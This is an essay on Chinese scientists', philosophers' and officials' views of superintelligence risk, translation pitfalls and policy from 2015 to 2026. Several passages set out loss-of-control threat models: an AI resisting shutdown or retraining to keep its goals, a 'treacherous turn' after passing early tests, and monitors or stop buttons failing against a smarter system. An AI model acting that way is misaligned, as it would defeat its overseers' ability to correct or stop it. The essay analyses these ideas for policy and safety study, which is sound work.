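# Chinese views on building superintelligence and on its ethical and legal limits

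## Who speaks about advanced AI in China, and how to read them

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Since 2015, Chinese scientists, philosophers, company founders and officials have publicly debated whether ASI is inevitable, whether building it is permissible, and what moral or legal limits should apply. The debate stayed among specialists for most of that time, but in 2026 it reached the top of the political system. Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, spoke in July about AI slipping out of control, and a Party journal warned in November that very advanced AI could threaten human survival. China and the United States lead the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, so Chinese views of these dangers affect what either country will do about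 them.

A few terms are central to the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, though Chinese speakers sometimes use the phrase more loosely. For example, when Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", he was talking about how hard existing neural networks are to control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three prominent researchers, includes the remark.

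The basic argument for worry begins with AI systems that can do AI research, because each generation can then help produce a more capable one. This is recursive self-improvement, and a rapid run of it would be an intelligence explosion (智能爆发). The result would be a system far more capable than its overseers. Its aims would come from training, and nobody has a reliable way to check that they match what its makers intended. If they don't match, the system has a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, since either would keep it from reaching its aims. Less capable overseers may miss the mismatch or notice it too late. Gao Wen, a Peking University dean who directs a major research laboratory, published a version of this argument with colleagues in 2021. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024), in *China's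 Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, quotes this line as an early sign of concern among China's scientific elite.

*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing could have a simple response to a rogue AI, which is to turn it off, shut down the internet and detain whoever is responsible. That would work if people caught the system in time and could reach the machines it runs on. It does not address the worry that overseers will notice too late. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run abroad.

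### Two words that mislead

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (no accidents) and "security" (no attacks or threats to the state), so English translators have to choose between them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the title of a draft Chinese national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET explains in a note that the draft mainly aims to keep AI systems from producing material the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. Readers who see only the English title may expect tests for dangerous capabilities. A related standard, also translated by CSET, includes guidelines for answering questions about Chinese politics and history, as well as a security assessment of the hardware supply chain.

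Translators also make the opposite mistake. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security issues" in a passage that goes on to mention Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people. Most English speakers would call these safety issues. *ChinAI #343*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids the choice by printing "Safety/Security".

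Context often settles the meaning. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders held every five years to plan economic and social policy, called in its official English text for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan points out that the clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that a separate section covers AI-generated content. This indicates that the clause is not another censorship measure, as readers familiar with Chinese internet regulation might assume. The official English is also softer than the Chinese, which Sheehan translates more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

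*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is an official requirement for technology, and it can also be misread. When Xi declared in 2018 that China must keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology, in Sheehan's reading, and much less to the technical safety of the systems. A foreign reader who knew the argument about superintelligence could easily mistake the statement for a pledge to keep machines under human command. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes the same point in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, where she writes that "control" may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. She saw the word *shikong* ("loss of control") as new in the speech, because Xi had not previously been known to use it about AI in particular. "Human control"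 is also ambiguous, and Lee (2026) asks in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* which humans would have that control.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

"China says" can introduce anything from a speech by Xi to a newspaper column. Xi's words carry the most weight, though they rarely settle details. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Xi sets the overall direction and acts as the final check, since no ministry will contradict his stated wishes, but officials and scholars work out the rules. Xi has micromanaged other matters, such as the crackdown on private tutoring, but as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign of this in AI regulation. A speech by Xi therefore commits the bureaucracy to act on a problem but leaves open what it will do and when. Decisions of the Party's Central Committee, including those of the Third Plenum, work in much the same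 way.

Because top-level wording changes slowly, analysts compare each text with the last. The official summary of a 2025 Politburo study session mentioned technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20* judged this one of the most specific treatments of safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to then, well beyond the vague language of 2018 and 2024. But a leader's statement about "AI" may have nothing to do with superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argues in an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, that AGI has always anchored how people in the United States see AI, whereas Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries.

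*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the Party's theory journal. An article there shows that an idea is acceptable in high Party circles and gives officials language they can safely repeat, but it doesn't create a rule. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called the journal's November 2026 warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

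Binding rules come mostly from the ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party organ that regulates the internet. The CAC drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and brought in other ministries to co-sign the final texts. Final measures commit the state and bind companies, but drafts do neither. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring chatbot providers to ensure "true and accurate" output, which no developer knew how to guarantee, but the regulation it later issued was significantly less restrictive.

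Other ministries speak for their own portfolios. Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the state planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed, but warns that the two camps blur in practice. A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits this pattern. Chen began with political security, including forged videos of senior leaders, and recommended stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, but did not recommend slowing development. The science ministry has less power to set binding rules. Its expert committee declared in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, but this was soft law from a single ministry. The phrase became a principle of the top leadership only when Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it two years later. Foreign ministry spokespeople state a diplomatic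 position, which is no guide to what companies in China must do.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's supervision. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it China's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its safety frameworks, which mention loss of control, show what officials worry about but carry no penalties. Its technical standards have more force because a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards before it can legally launch the model.

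Foreign readers see China's state newspapers first, but what these papers print commits the government to very little. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development and for tighter controls on chip exports to China. *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script", and the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that these official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei wrote about China, and that the wider technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some observers had taken the attacks to mean that China rejected all cooperation on safety.

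*Global Times* was not consistent even within a week. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report from the paper, carried by the Chinese site Guangming Online on September 10, that relayed three Anthropic researchers' fear that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. On September 14, the paper's English site published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which an expert warned that no "winner" of an AI race can escape the risks. Two days later, it published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which experts saw both sides of the American argument as a plan to contain China. These articles show which arguments editors found useful that week, but they are not enough to support a theory of Chinese policy.

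The state backs laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but their papers are research rather than statements of policy. A company's statements commit at most that company. Chinese executives have less influence on public policy debate than American ones, but they do have some. For example, Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" for deepfakes, and the CAC used it in the title of a regulation.

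University scholars cannot commit the state, but they may still be the better guide to where policy is heading because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee that produced the 2021 norms. As of 2024, Gao Wen was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. A proposal from someone in this position could become policy, but it competes with many others.

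### Whether the safety talk is sincere

Some American observers doubt that any of this reflects real concern. Thomas Mahnken, who works at a US defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 of a "suspicion" that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. More careful sceptics accept that the conversation exists but see it as a performance to persuade foreigners that China is being responsible.

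There is evidence that some Chinese talk of AI risk is meant for show, chiefly in diplomacy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but the text placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international bodies. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's primary function was to represent China internationally. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observes in DigiChina's forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that they have the same fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

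Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, also argues against taking company pledges at face value. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a commitment on AI *anquan*, released in Chinese and English, and Western analysts took it as a sign of convergence on catastrophic risk. Ten of those companies had also contributed to standards that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly, across 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville then asked approved chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programme and praised the government's work instead. This is good evidence that the signatories' *anquan* has a different emphasis from Anthropic's "safety". It is weaker evidence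 of bad faith, since a company can worry about both censorship and losing control of a model.

Mahnken's suspicion that these warnings are a performance for foreign audiences is wrong if taken literally. Most of the statements collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many come from speeches given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. One of the three scientists, Huang Tiejun of BAAI, was writing about machines that surpass the human brain in 2015, long before such writing was rewarded at any summit. Chinese readers still see such warnings. In July 2026 the researcher Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction has always existed. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) used that remark as its headline, and the large portal Sina carried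 the story.

The same essay argues that scholars have real freedom where the Party has not yet set a position, so what they say is some guide to what they think. Their disagreements support this, since people reading from a script would have agreed. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory urged an immediate shift of research towards safety. In September 2026, the foreign ministry and *China Daily*, which address foreigners most directly, were among the most dismissive of a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to look cautious.

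But a Chinese audience doesn't guarantee candour. Experts can perform for colleagues and funders, and the essay itself finds it plausible that some speak up to join a global class of technical visionaries. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. The argument that experts have latitude to express their own views is also getting weaker, because a scholar who warns about loss of control after Xi's July 2026 speech may be repeating an approved phrase, whereas the same warning in 2021 was a personal position. Even the influential policy figures who told Sheehan and Zhuang about their private worries were speaking to researchers at an American think tank.

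Actions are harder to fake than statements, and China's record on AI safety is mixed. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the preceding half-year. Shanghai AI Laboratory supports one of the country's largest groups doing such work, but BAAI has produced little of it, despite Huang's warnings. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with the head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, cites China's mandatory testing of consumer AI products before release as a reason not to assume the worst. Colville's account suggests that much of this testing concerns political content, however, and according to *AI Safety in China #21* the first national AI security standards covered current harms but not frontier risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse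 were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates".

So the scientists' concern looks genuine, and so does the state's, though it seems to be a low priority. A major state-affiliated think tank accepts in its safety report, summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, that AGI could escape control, but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. If the think tank had wanted only to impress foreigners, it would have ranked the problem higher.

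## Early Chinese arguments about machines smarter than people, 2015–2022

In January 2015 Huang Tiejun, the Peking University computer scientist who later led BAAI, argued in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* that people can build a "superbrain", meaning machine intelligence that matches or surpasses the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain, either physically in hardware or virtually in a simulation.

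He also expected a machine brain to surpass the original. Electronic components can be faster and smaller than neurons, and many sensors are already more precise than human sense organs. Machines had more and more data to learn from, and they could work without a break, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively. Since technology was advancing exponentially, Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines can surpass them. He expected AGI around 2045, according to the summary of his article in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

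Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity could then escape its physical limits and merge into the superbrain's "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He did not see this doubt as a reason to hold back, and ended by translating into Classical Chinese Alan Turing's remark that people can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there to do. But his reasons for thinking a superbrain possible do not support his hope that it would be generous, since speed, data and self-improvement would serve narrow aims just as well.

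### Sceptics, and a dispute over whether to try

Other researchers thought such forecasts were bad science. In February 2015, a Chinese translation of an essay by the blogger Tim Urban spread widely on the messaging app WeChat. Urban compared the birth of a superintelligent AI to the arrival of an almighty god and asked whether the god would be kind. Wang Weilian (王威廉, 2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in the column *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") of speculation and hand-drawn charts with no sources or real data. Wang asked in the subtitle whether the theory was science or junk science. The complaint also counts against Huang's dates, which depend on exponential trends, but it does not bear on his claim that nothing in principle prevents a machine brain.

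Some sceptics based their case on consciousness instead. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), a 2016 essay, argues that machines built on existing principles remain tools. According to the essay, AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, "learned" only in a metaphorical sense. Such a machine might pass for a person in conversation and still have no intentions or feelings, and it could go out of control only in the way an aircraft or a dam can. On this view, the serious danger is that a few people will use the technology to damage the freedom and dignity of everyone else.

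A Shanghai newspaper, *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017), printed a similar argument by Yu Hai, who was asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. Yu objected that this could happen only if machines were conscious, and so far they had intelligence without consciousness. Yu thought nobody could foresee whether engineers would ever be able to give machines a "heart", but that human survival would depend on the decision whether to do so. Yu trusted future people not to let their own creation destroy them.

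Both arguments assume that a machine has to be conscious to threaten people. In the basic argument for worry, a system is a threat if it has the wrong aims and can plan, whether or not it feels anything. Yu, in trusting future people, also assumes that they would make the decision together and would know in time what they had built.

By 2018 Chinese computer scientists were arguing over whether anyone should try to build AGI. Zhou Zhihua wrote in a magazine of the China Computer Federation that recent progress had come from narrow AI and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI. He was worried about AGI and advised against actively pursuing it. Huang, who would sign a call for a six-month pause in 2023, replied in the next issue that people cannot stay with narrow AI forever, that the evolution of intelligence is unstoppable, and that the mystery of consciousness still needed solving.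 Liu, Zhang and colleagues summarise the exchange in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", 2021).

If Huang was right that nobody can stop AGI, a laboratory that declines to build it only leaves the work to others. But Zhou observed that the field's mainstream was not pursuing AGI, which is some evidence against Huang, because the field could still choose whether to start.

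### The 2021 paper on AGI risk

Huang and Gao Wen were two of the seven co-authors of the 2021 paper. The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for it through an advisory project on safe and "controllable" AI development, so the work was close to government from the start. The co-authors observed that Chinese academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to the safety of AGI. They define AGI unusually, requiring one system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour but also treating consciousness as part of the idea.

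Liu and colleagues trace the risk to three sources:

- **Models that people cannot interpret.** A doctor with a brain-like diagnostic machine could judge its reliability only from statistics, because nobody would know which facts about the patient had produced the diagnosis.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are engineering failures, such as a European rocket launch that failed because a number was too precise for the hardware to store.
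- **Autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.** People set up the first system, but it could then write the rules for its own development far more efficiently than they could. Recursive self-improvement would eventually take it beyond human understanding.

These roughly match categories that Western safety researchers already used. The paper also borrows heavily from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, including his idea of a "treacherous turn". People can control a weak AI and need not fear it, but once it is more capable than they are, they can no longer tell whether it will keep obeying. Liu and colleagues conclude that good behaviour in early tests does not justify trust in the later system. This is the paper's strongest point, because it applies to any developer who tests a model, finds nothing wrong and then makes it more capable.

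The remedies are less convincing. For the research stage, the co-authors propose interpretable models, explicit rules against particular actions, and common standards for model design, training, data and safety. A separate monitor would watch the AGI and interrupt it when its actions conflict with the values its makers want it to have. But the monitor has to recognise bad actions, which becomes harder as the AGI becomes more intelligent than the people who designed the monitor.

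For systems already in use, the paper takes from Bostrom four ways to shape an AI's motives. People can write its rules or goals directly, train it to limit its own ambitions, start from an agent with good motives and enhance it, or have it work out the right standards for itself. Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that a set of rules could cover the huge range of situations needed and be right the first time. They also warn that a loosely worded goal can go wrong. An AI that must keep people smiling, for example, could make them happy or just stimulate their facial muscles. And an agent with good motives might lose them as it becomes more capable.

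*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds several confusions in the paper. Its co-authors recommend meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because they expect it to make models easier to interpret. But nobody can yet interpret much simpler mechanisms, and a general method of learning might well be even harder to interpret. They also hope that meta-learning will help AGI become conscious, although they list consciousness among the dangers. The Chinese text uses the same term (自主意识, "autonomous consciousness") in both places, which makes it harder to suppose that they mean two different things.

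The section on values has a similar problem. The co-authors first suggest evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score well, as a feasible way to give an AI human values. They then say that human values took many thousands of years to evolve, that copying the process would be very hard, and that it could work only in a full simulation of a human brain. The critic calls the discussion "a ramble of some related thoughts".

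The co-authors wanted people to design a *controlled* intelligence explosion, with starting conditions that keep the outcome within limits humans can accept. Foreign analysts quote the paper's line about a catastrophic "default result", but the co-authors did not conclude from it that people should refrain from building machines smarter than themselves. They did not explain how to find the right starting conditions, and their own doubts about rules, goals and tests suggest how hard that would be.

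### Zhang Bo on intelligence and obedience

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, worried more about existing AI systems. He divides the history of AI into three generations. The first consisted of expert systems, which applied rules written by people and were rigid and limited. The second learns from data and is far more capable, but it is fragile and hard to explain or control. The third should fix these faults by combining knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. In 2018 he wrote that AI needed to acquire real understanding and that true AI was still far away.

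Zhang also argues that a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent, so people cannot make it obey them completely. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that the third generation will be both more intelligent and easier to control. People could choose a machine's goals and let it choose its methods, but that would still allow the harm in the smiling example, which comes from the method.

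Zhang's 2022 remark that people had "already lost control" came in a speech at the Wuzhen Internet Conference. He had expected this only when machines came close to human intelligence. His main examples of present harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. He separated deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidents (误用). He wanted law and public scrutiny to deal with misuse. To prevent accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

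A neural network can fail in unexpected ways without resisting correction. But such failures make the prospect of a machine that does resist correction more worrying, because people who cannot reliably control a simple system have little reason to expect that they could control a smarter one. Zhang has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated".

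He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). The same essay on Chinese scientists' views suggests he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, Yu Hai's reassurance does not address his warning, since a machine could have all three and still not understand why anyone loves *Hamlet*.

### Philosophers on what superintelligence would change

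The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (韩水法, 2019) accepts in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI") that AI might surpass people in every intellectual respect and then dominate, enslave or even destroy them. But he rejects pessimism, and says most people despair about what AI will do while denying that human nature must change. He replies that people also raise their own intellectual powers when they invent and improve AI, and that from now on they must consciously advance their own evolution, physically as well as culturally.

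Like Huang, Han hopes that humanity will become something greater, but he wants people to improve themselves rather than merge into the evolution of the superbrain, as Huang imagined. Han's hope depends on people improving fast enough to keep up with machines, and Huang's list of machine advantages is a reason to doubt that they can.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has written about AI at greater length. *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter, is devoted to a translation of Zhao's essay on the risks of superintelligence. An English collection of Zhao's essays includes several from before ChatGPT. One is about how AI could become conscious of itself, another treats AI as "An Upgrade of Existence", and a third is titled "The Legitimate Limits of the Future".

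Zhao's term "ontological event" comes from a broader theory of history. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 he defined an event as ontological if it contains the beginning of a new problem, gives human life and thought a new origin, and lays a foundation for how people exist. In 2023 Zhao revised the definition so that an event qualifies if it is powerful enough to transform the structure of a civilisation and people's way of life. Inventing a technology, an institution or a belief can qualify.

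Under either definition, superintelligence could be an ontological event without being conscious or hostile. A perfectly obedient one would qualify if it changed what people live for. The argument about control leaves out this possibility, and Yang's group at Fudan University later used Zhao's concept to address it. But the definition does not settle which events people should permit. The revised version is also hard to apply in advance, because the size of an event usually becomes clear only afterwards.

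### Public opinion and official texts

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) gives some idea of how common these views were. It reports a survey with 1,032 valid responses, collected in China between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The survey used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 77% of respondents thought that people should develop it, and 68% thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity, so at least 45% held both views.

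People who worked in AI were less likely than those in other fields to see an existential risk. But among the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, 72% saw one, slightly more than in the whole sample, and 79% favoured development. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but the sample included only about 55 of them. In the written answers about risk, the most common fear was that people would be unable to control strong AI.

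Few respondents thought the matter urgent. The most common estimate for the arrival of strong AI was 2050, followed by some time after 2120. Only about 5% of the honoured experts expected AI to reach a human level of autonomy by 2030, while 21% expected it to be no more autonomous than a fruit fly. These long timelines may explain why so many supported building something they considered dangerous. The researchers spread the survey partly through their own WeChat contacts, so the sample does not represent the Chinese public. The question also combined human-level AI with superintelligence, so nobody can tell how many respondents would have accepted the first but refused the second.

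Superintelligence came up much less in official texts of these years. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the national strategy, called for safe, controlled and sustainable progress, as the former diplomat Fu Ying recalls in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. Fu mentions the plan when discussing everyday uses of AI, such as finance, healthcare and city management. Semi-official texts followed the country's leadership. The preface to the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021 by a state think tank and a research arm of the retailer JD.com, refers to the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI.

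The Beijing AI Principles, issued in 2019 by BAAI and partners that included leading universities, encouraged continuing research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. This recommendation placed no limit on what anyone could build.

The science ministry's 2021 ethical norms went further, at least on paper, by including a principle of permanent human control. Anyone who agrees with Zhang that people will lose control of machines smarter than themselves would have to read this as a ban on building them. Huang and his co-authors, who hoped to control even an intelligence explosion, could read it as permission to proceed with care. The wording leaves both readings open, and because the norms were not legally binding, developers never had to choose between them.

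## Warnings from scientists and diplomats, 2023–2024

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all laboratories, including those in China, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The letter did not call for an end to AI research, but it did say, with no time limit, that nobody should develop powerful AI without good grounds for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

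Huang Tiejun signed, although he had argued in 2018 that the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable. Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute.

Less prominent Chinese signatories gave varied reasons for signing the letter, not all of them fear of superintelligence, in an April 2023 report by the South China Morning Post. The Indian trade magazine Communications Today reprinted the report as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought ChatGPT had disproved predictions that AI would take decades or centuries to outsmart people. "We only have a couple of years," Cai said, and people should use the time to coach AI to be good, because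 they could not "simply pray" that a smarter AI would have compassion for them. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for better coordination among big companies and worried about lost jobs. Zhao Yaxiong, who ran a software start-up, disliked the new habit of using ChatGPT to grade research papers.

Leading Chinese technology companies said within days that they did not want a pause or slowdown, and promised more work on responsible AI instead. Their reply appears in a photo caption in China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an opinion piece with a headline in favor of a pause.

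### What Chinese respondents thought of a pause

Zeng and his colleagues asked 566 people across China about the letter's proposal in an anonymous online questionnaire. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that about 27% supported the pause, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% did not believe a pause would work. Some of the doubters called the letter "just a show".

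About 91% of respondents wanted a different remedy, a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance that would cover every large model serving the public. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause but 81% supported the framework. However, the question did not specify what the framework would require, so supporting it committed respondents to very little. Most respondents (85%) had already used products built on large models, and 86% expected continued work on them to benefit society.

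Ten days before the letter, Zeng and Sun released their larger 2021 survey. Most respondents favoured developing strong AI (human-level AI or superintelligence), and most saw it as an existential risk. Respondents could skip any of the 13 questions. AI scholars and developers made up 29% of the sample, people in other natural sciences 27%, scholars in the humanities and social sciences 5%, and people in other professions the rest. More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable, as did 81% of the respondents with academic honours.

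About 69% of respondents thought strong AI could live in harmony with people, and nearly the same share thought people would be willing to live in harmony with it. Many of them must also have been among the 68% who saw an existential risk. The two views are consistent if these respondents thought extinction was possible but unlikely. The survey cannot confirm that they did, because it covered only whether strong AI poses such a risk, not how large the risk is.

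Zeng and Sun also concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. They based this on the 89% of respondents who chose some date, including the option "after 2120", and on an earlier survey in which the corresponding date for AI researchers was about 2109. This is weak evidence for their conclusion because "after 2120" has no upper limit.

They themselves recommended studying the dangers early rather than preventing development, because they said preventing it would go against the majority's wishes. Zeng could hold that view and still sign the letter, which proposed a six-month delay rather than a ban.

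### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask anyone to stop building AI or to take any other specific action, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were able to sign it while their companies went on building larger models.

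Three of the more than 370 initial signatories were Chinese researchers, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). They were Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean who had been president of the internet company Baidu. The list of signatories also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Of the four, only Zeng is known to have also signed the pause letter.

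### The Security Council, July 2023

On 18 July 2023 Britain convened the first UN Security Council debate on AI. The verbatim record, the Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), includes speeches by two Chinese speakers. Zeng spoke as an invited expert and called his remarks a personal view, while Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for the Chinese government.

Zeng told the Council that existing AI systems, including chatbots, process information without understanding it, and nobody should trust them to make decisions in place of people. He even objected to chatbots writing "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. He wanted people to keep control of all weapons that use AI and to make every final decision about nuclear weapons. He also wanted governments to keep AI out of diplomatic negotiations, where it could exploit human deception and distrust.

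Zeng then said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, an AI system could exploit human weaknesses without even knowing "what we mean by humans, death and life". He saw this lack of understanding as part of the danger, because a system that does not know what death is cannot hold back from causing it. Some of the sceptics of 2016 and 2017 had instead found it reassuring that machines have no understanding or consciousness.

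Zeng's long-term concern was that "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He thought a solution might take decades. His team's early research suggested that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

A superintelligence with no reason to protect people would not necessarily harm them, so the argument also needs a reason why it might. Zeng came close to giving one in a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes. He said a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants" and noted that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. Just as people can destroy an anthill to build a road without any hostility toward ants, a superintelligence could harm people if its aims required land, energy or materials that they need.

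One possible reply is that developers could train a system to value people, which would give it the missing reason. But they would also have to verify that the training had worked, and Huang and his co-authors explained in their 2021 paper why good behaviour in early tests would not prove it. Zeng's suggestion that people should treat other species better is harder to assess. A superintelligence that learned from human conduct might treat people better as a result, but Zeng did not explain in the speech why it would copy that conduct.

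Zhang Jun's speech was broader and more cautious. He called AI a "double-edged sword" and said it was still at an early stage. The main threat to peace he named was its misuse by terrorists. He also said that AI's effects might exceed the limits of human understanding and that people must keep it from running away "like a wild horse", but he did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

Under the heading of safety and controllability, he asked countries to set up risk warning and response mechanisms and to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". He also said they should test AI throughout its life cycle, so that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". China's own English translation, which MIRI quotes, has "stop button" instead. A pause, unlike a stop, suggests that the system will run again once people have checked it.

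Either button would work only if the system did not resist and people could find every copy of it. Zhang did not say who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment. He also wanted each country to govern AI according to its national conditions, which suggests separate national buttons more than a shared one. He was firmer about companies, saying that leading ones should avoid developing or using technologies that may have serious negative consequences. Read literally, that could rule out building a superintelligence, although he did not draw this conclusion.

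Much of the rest of the speech was about access to technology. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress. The American delegate, who spoke next, said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Mozambique was more specific than either about existential risk and proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence of it emerged.

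UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Zhang said only that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study. Three months later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions on creating such an institution.
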